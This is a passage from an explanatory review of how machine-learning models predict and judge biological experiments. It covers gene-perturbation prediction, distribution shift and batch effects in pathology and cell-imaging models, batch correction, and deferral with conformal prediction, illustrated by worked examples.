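Unpublished results can be predictable, too. If ten papers have shown that a gene slows growth in ten kinds of cell, it very likely does so in an eleventh. A larger Bio-Probe would be more informative if the academics also recorded their own forecasts beforehand. Evaluators could then score the model separately on the results that surprised the people who knew the experiment best.

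### Predicting what happens when genes are altered

Experiments that alter genes provide thousands of results to predict. Biologists can switch off a gene in a cell, or turn it up, and measure how much RNA the cell makes from each gene. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, too many to test. Developers have trained neural networks to predict the untested results. The model takes the gene or genes to be altered and returns an expected RNA level for every gene.

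*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven of these models with much simpler arithmetic. One dataset came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and predicted the results for the other half.

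The simple method added the effects of changing each gene alone. If turning up gene A raises an RNA by 0.5 units on a logarithmic scale and turning up gene B raises it by 0.3, the method predicts a rise of 0.8 for the pair. All seven deep models had larger errors than this method.

Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict an interaction, which is when their combined effect differs from that sum. Interactions are the main reason to build a more complicated model, but the deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that assumed the cells would not change.

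For a single gene that nobody has altered in the training data, there is nothing to add up. One baseline here is the average response to all the other alterations. Another is a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of predicted RNA levels, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each altered one. G holds a short list of numbers describing each measured gene, and P holds a similar list for each altered gene. W is a grid of weights, fitted to the training data, that combines the two descriptions, and b is the average level of each RNA. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. The linear model did best when P came from experiments that had altered the same genes in another type of cell. Descriptions learned from huge collections of unaltered cells helped much less. More data on the effects of interventions may therefore help more than a more elaborate network.

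Other researchers have replied that the usual measures of error are unfair to deep models. Altering one gene often leaves most of the others nearly unchanged, so predicting little change scores well. Suppose an alteration raises 20 of 1,000 RNAs by 1 unit each. A model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 20. Another model gets all 20 right but is wrong by 0.2 on each of the remaining 980, so its total is 980 × 0.04, or about 39. The first model has the lower total error, although a biologist could use only the second to identify which genes responded.

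In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) looked for measures that reliably separate good predictions from uninformative ones, for instance by giving more weight to the genes that respond. They found that deep models do better than predicting the average on these measures. Their criticism that older measures don't separate the two reliably seems right. But weighting the responsive genes more heavily penalizes false alarms among the other genes less, and a laboratory would waste time following those up. Beating the average response is also a low standard for a model meant to judge whether a particular readout is believable.

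Newer models are trained on much more data. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released State, a model trained on data from more than 100 million altered cells. Arc reported that State beat simple baselines. The model is designed for the harder problem of predicting responses in cell types where few or none of the alterations have been tried, which is a form of distribution shift.

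The simple sum is already useful for judging results because it gives a specific prediction for any pair of genes whose single effects are known. A laboratory can flag the pairs whose measured results differ from that prediction and repeat those experiments first, without using a neural network.

### What a good predictor could do as a judge

A predictor is most clearly useful for deciding which experiments are worth the effort. In the example of the 1,000 drugs, it would be worth repeating all 135 blots that showed a drop, using fresh cells, because about 32 of the 40 working drugs would show a second drop, compared with only 9 or 10 of the 95 others. With a separate prediction for each drug, the laboratory could then decide which drugs need a third blot.

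A predictor could also help researchers choose the next experiment. If a well-calibrated model gives one outcome a 95% chance, researchers will usually learn little from running the experiment. In information theory, an experiment with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information, and one with chances of 95% and 5% yields 0.29 bits on average. This is only a rough guide, because an uncertain result may be trivial and an unlikely one may be important enough to test for, such as a 5% chance that a drug damages the heart.

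Predictions help much less in checking whether a measurement is valid, because the predictor does not examine the readout. In the Western blot described earlier, loading half as much sample made the protein level seem to halve. If everyone had expected the drug to lower that protein, an accurate predictor would have made the false result look more convincing. A laboratory that checked only surprising results would miss such errors. In the family of drugs where half work, 50 of the 450 drops are false, and none of them would look surprising.

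The opposite mistake is to dismiss surprising results that are true. A rule that rejected every result with less than an even chance of being real would correctly reject most of the 135 surprising drops, but it would also discard all 40 of the drugs that work. It would probably have rejected Cech's self-splicing RNA too. Because that result was improbable, his group had good reason to run another experiment rather than stop.

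*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic test that picks which ideas should go on to trials in patients. The replication project showed that many findings that pass this test don't hold up. The number of real effects it rejects is unknown, because few people return to an idea that looked wrong. A predictor could make this worse over time. If laboratories dropped the results it rated unlikely, those results would never reach the literature, and the next model would be trained on a literature with even fewer surprising results. A laboratory could estimate the loss by repeating a random sample of the results it had dismissed and counting how many turned out to be real.

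## Why models fail when the laboratory or the assay changes

Laboratories use models on samples that did not exist during training. By then, a laboratory may have bought a new microscope, changed a stain or switched to another type of cell. As Alam, Basava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine learning in biological research*, the usual goal is a model that works on new data from the same distribution as the training data. When the distribution changes, the model may perform poorly despite a good score on the original test.

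### Three kinds of change

Let x be the input to a model, such as an image of cells, and y the correct label, such as "alive" or "dead". The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. Distribution shift means that it differs between training and use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

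P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance of each label given the input. P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(x | y) describes the inputs that go with it. Different factors can change:

- **The inputs.** P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a laboratory starts growing its cells more densely. A dying cell still looks like a dying cell, but the training set had few crowded images, so the model may outline two touching cells as one.
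- **The frequency of labels.** P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. A developer might train a model on equal numbers of active and inactive drugs. In a real screen perhaps one drug in a hundred is active, although the active ones look just as they did before.
- **The meaning of an input.** P(y | x) changes, so the same input needs a different label. Ma (2025), a data scientist in biotechnology, describes a public dataset that marks molecules as active or inactive but merges results from laboratories with different cut-offs. A molecule that blocks 40% of an enzyme's activity could be active in one laboratory and inactive in the next.

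A new laboratory often brings several of these changes at once. In the typical project that Ma describes, the team works with HEK293 cells, while the public data come from HEK293T cells. Both lines come from human kidney, but HEK293T carries an extra viral gene and makes more protein from DNA that researchers add. A brightness that is ordinary in HEK293T could be unusually high in HEK293, and the images would also differ overall. The public dataset also leaves out temperature, acidity and incubation time, so nobody can tell later whether they mattered.

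Comparing new images with old ones can reveal a change in the inputs without any labels. A change in what the images mean is harder to notice because they may look the same. Detecting it requires new labels or a control, as with the Western blots whose identical bands required different conclusions.

### What a shift does to a drug screen

A change in label frequency can make a model much less useful even though its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model looks for hits in a drug screen, meaning compounds with the desired effect. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it finds 95% of the hits. Its specificity is also 95%, so it correctly rejects 95% of everything else. With 10,000 compounds, this happens:

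| Situation | Hits | Hits the model finds | False alarms | Positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the compounds are hits | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% are hits | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% are hits and specificity falls to 85% | 100 | 95 | 1,485 | 6% |

In the second situation there are 99 inactive compounds for every hit, so a 5% error rate on them produces about five false alarms for every hit. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the model is still 95% accurate, and a program that rejected every compound would be 99% accurate without finding any hits.

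In the last situation, a new laboratory's staining also makes more of the inactive compounds look active, so someone has to retest 1,580 compounds to find 95 hits. The retesting is expensive, but the laboratory will notice the problem because most of the retests fail. A stain that lowered sensitivity would be harder to notice. If the model found only 60 of the 100 hits, the laboratory would probably never learn about the other 40, because people seldom retest compounds that a model has rejected.

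### Batch effects and shortcuts

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples processed at different times, in different places or with different materials. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) notes that these effects appear even when researchers try to control temperature, humidity and reagent concentration. Combining data from several laboratories adds more causes. For Cell Painting, an assay that stains parts of the cell with six fluorescent dyes, *Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling* (2026) lists differences between laboratories, protocols and microscopes. For slides of human tissue, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in how doctors take the biopsy and how laboratories cut, stain and scan it.

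The harm a batch effect does depends on how closely the batches match the groups being compared. If a laboratory images all its treated cells on Monday and all its untreated cells on Tuesday, no model can separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the day. If it images both groups on both days, the batch effect is mostly a nuisance.

A model can also learn to recognise the batch instead of the biology, which is called shortcut learning. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and 900 of A's show tumour but only 100 of B's do. Their stains differ slightly in colour. A model that used only the colour, and called every image from A a tumour and every image from B normal, would be right 90% of the time. It would do equally well on held-out images from the same two hospitals, so an ordinary test would not expose the shortcut. At a third hospital, where half the images show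 tumour and colour is unrelated to the diagnosis, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a case from the work of Kömen and colleagues. A model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

Large public collections can lead to the same mistake. The Cancer Genome Atlas holds samples from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of its source codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. Any feature of an image that reveals the source code therefore also reveals the type of cancer.

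### Early measurements on unseen hospitals and batches

WILDS collected ten datasets to measure how much accuracy models lose under realistic shifts. Koh and colleagues treat data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital or one batch:

P_train = Σ q_d P_d

P_d is the distribution of data in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the training data. When the model is used, theyield of data from each domain differs from its share in training. For a new hospital, q_d was zero, so the model was trained on none of its slides.

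One dataset has about 456,000 small images of lymph nodes from five hospitals. A model trained to detect tumour in these images was right 93.2% of the time on new images from the hospitals in its training set, but only 70.3% of the time on images from another hospital, so its error rate was more than four times as high. Some of the difference may have arisen because the other hospital's images were harder to classify.

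In Koh and colleagues' test on cell images, recognising the batch could not give away the treatment, because each training batch contained every treatment once. The model had to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments, including no treatment, a group of cells had received. It scored 29.9% on batches it had not trained on, and 39.8% on the same batches when the training set included some of their images. The ten-point loss probably came from changes in how the cells looked between batches.

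These models are old, and newer ones score much higher on similar data. Koh and colleagues also chose only datasets in which the shift substantially reduced performance, leaving out others where it had little effect, including one on where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types. WILDS therefore shows how large the loss can be but not how often a laboratory should expect it.

### Whether large models still encode the hospital

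Developers have since trained much larger models for pathology, some on more than a million slides. These foundation models turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers, called features, and other researchers train simple classifiers on the features for particular tasks. The hospital an image comes from may still affect the results despite this wider training. Kömen and colleagues point out that the usual training method, which needs no labels, is designed to capture any difference between images, including technical ones.

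If a model's features contain information about the hospital, a simple classifier can detect it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested ten models this way. For all but one of them, the classifier identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer. Kömen and colleagues then tested 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres, and the accuracy was 88% to 98%, according to BIFOLD.

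These numbers are less worrying than they seem, because a pathologist may also recognise another hospital's stain and still make the right diagnosis. Information about the source does harm when it outweighs the biological information. De Jong and colleagues found signs that this sometimes happens. When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of a different cancer from the same hospital.

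Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured which of the two dominates for each image. They found the five most similar images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and the five most similar with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. If d_bio is the average distance to the first group and d_hosp the average distance to the second, the margin is:

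margin = (d_hosp − d_bio) / (d_hosp + d_bio)

If d_hosp is 0.3 and d_bio is 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which means the diagnosis matters more than the hospital. Swapping the distances gives −0.2.

On lymph node images, the best of 20 models by this measure had a zero or negative margin for 9% of images, and the worst had one for 99%. Ordinary accuracy would hardly have distinguished the two, because a simple classifier could detect tumour with 98% accuracy using one model's features and 97% using the other's.

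Grisi and colleagues also checked whether the margin predicts real mistakes. They trained classifiers on sets of images in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, like hospitals A and B above. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 for hospitals in the training set and 0.64 to 0.85 for new ones, where other differences also affect accuracy. A laboratory that has labelled images from several sources can therefore use a model's features to get some warning of how the model will behave.

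### The same slides on five scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners. They used features from 14 models to predict tumour grade and the status of three proteins that guide treatment.

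The scanner made little difference to the AUC, the usual measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The scores themselves changed, but the AUC depends only on their order, which mostly stayed the same.

Suppose four slides score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on one scanner and 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on another. The order is the same, so the AUC is too. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies two slides as high-risk on the first scanner and only one on the second. In the same way, a new machine can change the sensitivity and specificity in the drug screen without changing the AUC.

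Thiringer and colleagues used kappa to measure how well each model's predictions agreed across the five scanners. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and the task. Two of the scanners were the same product, and the models' features matched almost perfectly between them, so the disagreement came mainly from differences between products.

Other studies are more reassuring. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared three scanners and found an average weighted kappa of 0.87 to 0.96 for agreement on cancer grades. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for a neighbouring grade, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Thiringer and colleagues. But most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most of the rest differed by only one grade. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study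 of soft tissue tumours, also found encouraging results, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

Which models appear most robust also depends on the test. Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, tied for the highest typical margin in the hospital test by Grisi and colleagues. In the scanner test, it was among the worst at keeping similar slides together. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) found two other models more robust than Virchow2 to changes in the standard tissue stain, whereas de Jong and colleagues had found Virchow2 more robust than those two to changes of hospital. A laboratory about to change its scanner therefore can't rely on a test that compared hospitals.

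Classifiers that identify dividing cells, a task on which pathologists themselves disagree, are also sensitive to these changes. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites several studies in which such classifiers lost accuracy on new scanners and new types of tumour. Extra training on matched slides can reduce the effect of scanners and stains, but the methods that Kömen and colleagues tried did not eliminate it.

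### Cells and their surroundings

The evidence on cell images is harder to interpret. Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, tested three image models on Cell Painting data. They gave each model the same cells in two forms, one with the surroundings visible and one with everything outside the cell blacked out. Each model then had to take samples from a batch outside its training set and find samples with the same treatment in the other batches. The table shows how often a match was among the ten closest, for whichever model did best on each dataset with the surroundings visible:

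| Dataset | Treatments | Surroundings visible | Cell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 (genes silenced) | 1,108 | 74% | 32% |
| RxRx3-core (genes disabled) | 735 | 31% | 10% |
| JUMP-CP (chemical compounds) | 1,466 | 17% | 14% |

Pixels outside the cell accounted for most of the models' performance on the first two datasets. These pixels mattered much less on JUMP-CP, where ten sites supplied the images and researchers randomised the compounds' positions on the plates. Many compounds in JUMP-CP have weak effects, so distribution shift does not explain all of the low scores there.

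Treis and colleagues conclude that the signal in the background does not carry over to new batches. Their results fit this poorly, because the background also helped on the batch outside the training set. Some of the signal may be biological. If silencing a gene slows growth, the cells will have fewer neighbours in any laboratory. Or the batches may share a technical pattern, such as the position of each treatment on the plate.

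Cell numbers alone probably don't explain it. When Treis and colleagues added marks showing the local density to the blacked-out images in RxRx3-core, one model recovered only 8% of what it had lost. Until someone separates the two explanations, it is hard to say how much of the 74% would remain in a different laboratory. Some evidence also suggests that models can work across datasets. *CellPainTR* (2025) reports a model that worked on a new Cell Painting dataset without retraining and outperformed methods fitted to that dataset.

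### The argument from novelty

In all these tests, a model has to recognise something known in a new setting. Discovery could be a more serious problem. The argument is that a learned model is dependable only on data like its training data, and the most valuable result in biology may be unlike anything in those data. The model would then be least dependable where good judgement matters most. Koh and colleagues support the premise about training data, since they accept that nobody can expect models to cope with arbitrary shifts.

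But a result with new implications can look ordinary. Cech's self-splicing RNA appeared as a band on a gel, a common readout in molecular biology. A model for reading gels would probably have read the band correctly. Its presence in the negative control was new. In such cases the argument applies to drawing the conclusion but hardly to reading the measurement.

The argument is stronger when the readout is also new, because a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to pick one of them. A model trained on the 1,139 treatments in WILDS would assign one of those treatments to any cell, even one doing something no biologist had seen before. Fixed rules can have a similar effect, as when Codex discarded the dense clusters in BIABench.

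Technical differences can also obscure small effects. When Grisi and colleagues moved from a simpler diagnosis of prostate biopsies to six finer grades, the hospital influenced all four models they tested more than the biology did for the typical biopsy. The two sets of biopsies also differed in other ways, so the finer grades may not be the only cause.

A model could instead flag any image that looks unfamiliar, but most flags would mark technical errors, which also look unfamiliar. If 5 samples in 10,000 show a new biological effect, 200 have bubbles, debris or poor focus, and the model flags all 205, only about 2% of its flags would mark the new effect. A biologist would still have to look at only 205 samples instead of 10,000.

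Experts also misjudge unfamiliar results. The first explanation that Cech's group considered was wrong, and their discovery depended more on their willingness to run another experiment than on a correct first judgement. A fair test of the argument would compare how much accuracy experts and the model each lose on unfamiliar results.

Unlike a single-assay model, an agent can propose such a follow-up experiment. However, the agents in LabBench were poor at choosing which experiment to run first. If that is typical, this weakness may limit discovery more than unfamiliar images do.

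### Do general language models suffer less?

General language models should cope better with change than models built for one assay, because their training covers many more assays and laboratories. The agents in BIABench worked on images from 16 different studies without special training, whereas a single-assay model could not have done most of the tasks. A researcher can also tell an agent that the camera has changed or that only 1% of compounds are likely to be hits. A single-assay model usually cannot take in that information.

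The evidence on general language models is mostly indirect, because the hospital and scanner tests covered image models instead. Two of the 14 models tested by Thiringer and colleagues, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were trained on images paired with captions, and they were generally the most consistent across scanners. For one pair of scanners, CONCHv1.5 matched a slide to a second scan of the same slide 82% of the time, compared with 26% for Phikon-v2, a model trained on images alone.

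Thiringer and colleagues think the variety of the training data is the most likely reason. But the models also differ in design, and CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were not among the most accurate on the prediction tasks. The amount of training data is a less reliable explanation. Kömen and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust, while Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship.

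In the tests by Treis and colleagues, DINOv3, which learned from ordinary photographs before some further training on cells, beat the microscopy model OpenPhenom on new batches in all three datasets. But SubCell, another microscopy model, did better than DINOv3 on two of them. In the hospital test by Grisi and colleagues, an older model from the same family as DINOv3 had fewer images dominated by the hospital than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was slightly worse than all 20 at detecting tumour. Training on ordinary photographs evidently doesn't have to make a model more fragile, but it may make it somewhat less accurate.

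In the closest thing to a direct test of language models, researchers secretly changed the volumes that laboratory equipment dispensed. This was a change in meaning, since the same recipe now gave a different result. The models recovered in just over half of the affected runs. Agents also scored lower on many three-dimensional and time-lapse images, so their broad training has gaps.

A better test would give a language model images of the same slides from several scanners, with the same written request, and count how often its answer changed. The test would also need repeated runs on each scan, because an agent's results vary even between identical runs, and that variation could easily be mistaken for an effect of the scanner.

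## Correcting for such changes and handing cases back to experts

Instead of training a new model after changing its microscope, a laboratory can correct the new images, adjust the existing model to them, or ask experts to judge the results that the model is most likely to get wrong. Many of these remedies rely on samples the laboratory already understands.

### Normalising against controls on the same plate

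Drug screens normally include negative controls on every plate, usually cells that received only the solvent. These cells should look the same everywhere, so a consistent difference between the controls on two plates is probably technical.

The simplest correction subtracts the controls' average from each measurement on the plate and divides the result by the controls' standard deviation. Suppose the controls have an average brightness of 100 on one plate and 150 on another, with standard deviations of 10 and 15. A treated sample with a brightness of 130 on the first plate is then as unusual as one with a brightness of 195 on the second, because both are three standard deviations above their controls' average.

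An image has many features that vary together, so researchers often use a version called sphering:

ã = Σ^(−1/2) (a − μ)

Here a is the list of features for one sample and μ is the controls' average. Σ records how much each feature varies among the controls and which features vary together. The formula shrinks the directions in which controls vary most, since that variation is presumably technical. *A Decade in a Systematic Review*, which covers Cell Painting research, cites a case in which sphering raised a score for agreement between repeated samples from 18–37% to 83–84%. Other studies found less consistent gains, which plate layout may have inflated. If a compound always sits in the same well, its repeats may match because of their position.

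Sanchez-Fernandez, Pinetz and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Domain Gap in Biomedical Imaging by In-Context Control Samples*, built the correction into the neural network. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data. Theirs is trained to recalculate the averages for each new batch from that batch's controls and treated samples, without needing labels.

The task was to recognise eight compounds with well-known effects. An ordinary network was right 93.9% of the time on familiar batches and 86.2% on new batches from the same laboratory. The adjusted network scored 93.0% on the new batches, and a version that used only the treated samples did just as well.

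The controls became essential when the mix of compounds changed. With a very uneven mix, the version without controls fell to 22.8%, far worse than making no adjustment, while the version with controls scored 89.4%. Suppose a new microscope adds 10 units of brightness and the compounds on a plate add 6. The treated samples are 16 units brighter on average, and subtracting all 16 removes the compounds' effect too. Using only the controls would give the correct adjustment of 10, but an estimate from a handful of them is noisy. Using equal numbers of treated samples and controls would give 13, which is slightly wrong but less noisy.

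Correcting for a change of laboratory was harder. The method raised accuracy from 67.0% to 88.4% in one direction and from 49.8% to 77.6% in the other, recovering about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Controls also can't reveal a change that doesn't affect them. For example, if a new stain is weak only in dying cells, healthy controls will look normal.

### Training on many laboratories and aligning batches

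A model trained in several laboratories might learn to ignore the differences between them. Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer (2026), in *BatchBench*, trained networks on Cell Painting images from eight laboratories, used a ninth to choose settings, and tested them on four others. The network had to say which of 2,000 compounds the cells had received:

| Method | All images | Eight positive controls | 293 reference compounds | Other compounds |
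|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.5% | 46.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Trained to hide which laboratory an image came from | 17.0% | 46.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Adjusted to each new plate | 26.0% | 66.5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

Training on eight laboratories was evidently not enough. Adjusting to each plate helped, but mostly for the positive controls, which have strong effects and about 6,000 images each in the public data, compared with about 12 for most other compounds. Random guessing would score 0.05%, but a program that always named the same positive control would score about 4.5% overall, so even 26% is less impressive than a comparison with random guessing suggests.

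Topf and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the images and the chemical structures of all 2,000 compounds. It identified 41 of 46,150 images, roughly what guessing would produce. It had seen no examples of what each compound does, and an expert without them would probably have failed too.

Developers can also train a model further on scans of the same tissue from different equipment, so that it learns to treat them alike. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* found that a small update of this kind also improved results on most tasks. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised ten models' average score on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87 through further training.

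Other methods leave the model unchanged and align the features from different batches. Some pair samples from two batches that are each other's closest match, then shift the batches to bring the pairs together, on the assumption that both samples in a pair show the same biology. Another method, Harmony, repeatedly groups similar samples into clusters that mix the batches and corrects the differences between batches within each cluster.

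*Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on Cell Painting data. Harmony and a pairing method called Seurat RPCA ranked in the top three in all five tests. But for batches from one laboratory, ordinary normalisation was nearly as good. With several types of microscope and more than a few hundred compounds, where laboratories most need correction, no method removed the batch effects adequately. Harmony also must reprocess the whole collection whenever a batch arrives, which can change the values behind earlier judgments.

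Pairing cells across batches is risky when a new batch contains a kind of cell that the others lack, because the closest match may be a different kind of cell. In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested eight methods on single-cell RNA data and found that many, including Seurat, created false patterns.

### How correction can erase real biology

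Correction is most dangerous when the batches coincide with the treatments. In the earlier example, the treated cells were imaged on Monday and the untreated ones on Tuesday, so subtracting each day's average would give both groups the same average, whatever the drug did. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes designs with one treatment per batch as extreme but not uncommon.

If treatment partly overlaps with the day of measurement, subtracting each day's average removes part of the treatment's real effect. Suppose a drug raises a reading from 0 to 10 and there is no batch effect. Monday has nine treated samples and one untreated, and Tuesday has the reverse. Subtracting the daily averages of 9 and 1 leaves the treated samples with an average of 1.8 and the untreated ones with −1.8, so the measured effect shrinks from 10 to 3.6.

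Some programs avoid this by estimating the treatment and batch effects together and removing only the batch effect. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that this can make later analyses too confident. In the example, each day has only one sample to compare with the other nine. By their formula, the 20 samples provide about as much information as 7 split evenly between the two groups, but a program given the corrected table will count all 20.

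Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which some batches contained only one of the two. They found 2,011 genes with significantly different activity when they corrected the data for batch differences before testing, but only 11 when they included the batches in the statistical model instead.

The Mouse ENCODE Consortium, which studies the mouse genome, had a similar problem when it compared gene activity in human and mouse samples. It reported that the samples grouped mainly by species, which was surprising because earlier studies had found that matching tissues resembled each other across species. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used identifiers in the raw files to work out which samples the laboratory had sequenced together. Only one of the five batches contained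 both species. After they corrected for batch, the samples grouped mainly by tissue.

The reanalysis undermines the original conclusion but can't firmly establish the opposite one, because the correction may have removed real differences between species. A model that received only the final table of gene activity could not have detected the problem. The reliable solution is to spread the treatments across batches before the experiment starts.

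Correction can also leave enough of a batch effect for a model to exploit. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested pathology models on data in which tissue type coincided completely with the hospital. Even after one common method of standardising the stain, several models had an AUC near zero, meaning they ranked the two types the wrong way round almost every time.

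### Recalibrating on a few local labels

A laboratory can also have experts label a small sample of its own results and use the labels to adjust the model's cut-off. In the earlier example of four slides on two scanners, the second scanner lowered every score but kept the slides in the same order. Using local labels, the laboratory would move the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.3. If the second scanner had changed the order, no cut-off would have restored the original classifications.

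Sometimes the laboratory only needs to know how common each label is. In the earlier drug screen, learning that 1% of the compounds were hits, rather than half, would be enough to correct the expected share of positive calls that are right from 95% to 16%. However, estimating a low frequency takes many labels, because a random sample of 200 compounds would contain only about two hits.

Measuring the same samples under old and new conditions gives a more direct comparison. Ma recommends such "bridging experiments" before merging public and in-house data, but says that teams often lack the time or money. In that case, Ma suggests training a separate model on each dataset and letting people who know the experiments decide how much weight to give each prediction. The consortium behind the Cell Painting data made bridging easier by including a plate of the same 302 compounds in every batch.

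### Deferral

Deferral means passing a case to a human expert instead of letting the model decide it. The usual rule is to defer the cases in which the model has least confidence. In a hypothetical example, a model judges 10,000 results, experts decide the 2,000 with the lowest confidence, and the model's judgments stand for the rest.

| | Before a shift | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Results the model misjudges | 1,000 | 2,000 |
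| Errors among the 2,000 that experts take | 700 | 600 |
| Errors among the 8,000 that the model keeps | 300 | 1,400 |
| Error rate among those it keeps | 3.75% | 17.5% |

The model's errors doubled, but the error rate among the results not sent to experts rose almost fivefold, because the model's confidence had become a worse guide to its mistakes. Choosing 2,000 results for the experts by confidence caught 700 errors before the shift and 600 after it, while choosing them at random would have caught 200 before and 400 after. The experts' workload did not change, so the laboratory would have had no obvious warning.

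A laboratory could send a result to an expert whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed level. Experts would receive more cases if the model's confidence fell. But if the model made more mistakes while its confidence stayed high, the laboratory would get no warning from this rule.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible labels with a guaranteed error rate. If the set contains more than one label, or none, the laboratory can defer the case. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error level, the procedure is:

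1. Take 99 results with known labels that the model did not train on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n cases and an error level α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new result, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and keep every label at or below the threshold.

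Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3. An image with a 95% probability of being usable gets only the label "usable". If the probabilities are 60% usable and 40% spoiled, the image gets both labels and an expert decides.

The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model produces more sets with several labels.

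This argument fails when the data shift. If a new scanner makes the model do worse, the new scores will tend to rank near the top. If 30% of them exceed the old threshold, the sets will contain the true label only 70% of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in label frequency also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating on local cases can restore the guarantee.

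Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If 50 of 100 sets contain both possible labels, those sets cannot be wrong, so all ten permitted errors could fall among the 50 sets with a single label. One in five of the answers that the laboratory accepted without review would then be wrong.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested conformal prediction on prostate biopsies. They used 6,951 biopsies to train a model and 837 to calibrate it. They set separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer, with an error level of 0.1%. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the model alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction, it made one error and sent 175 biopsies, or 22%, to a pathologist.

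That single error is consistent with the 0.1% target, but the calibration set was too small to guarantee that rate. By the ranking argument, a set with 366 cancers cannot guarantee an error rate below 1 in 367, or about 0.3%.

The error rates exceeded the chosen levels on slides from a different scanner and from two other laboratories, as the theory predicts. Olsson and colleagues could detect the change statistically with 49 biopsies from the new scanner, and with 10 and 12 from the two laboratories. A laboratory could therefore run a small test for such a change before relying on the model.

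They also tested 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue that pathologists find difficult. The model alone got 44 wrong. With conformal prediction it made only 3 errors, but 143 biopsies, or 80%, went to a pathologist. This is encouraging for the argument from novelty, since the method mostly flagged that it could not decide, but it saved pathologists little work on these cases.

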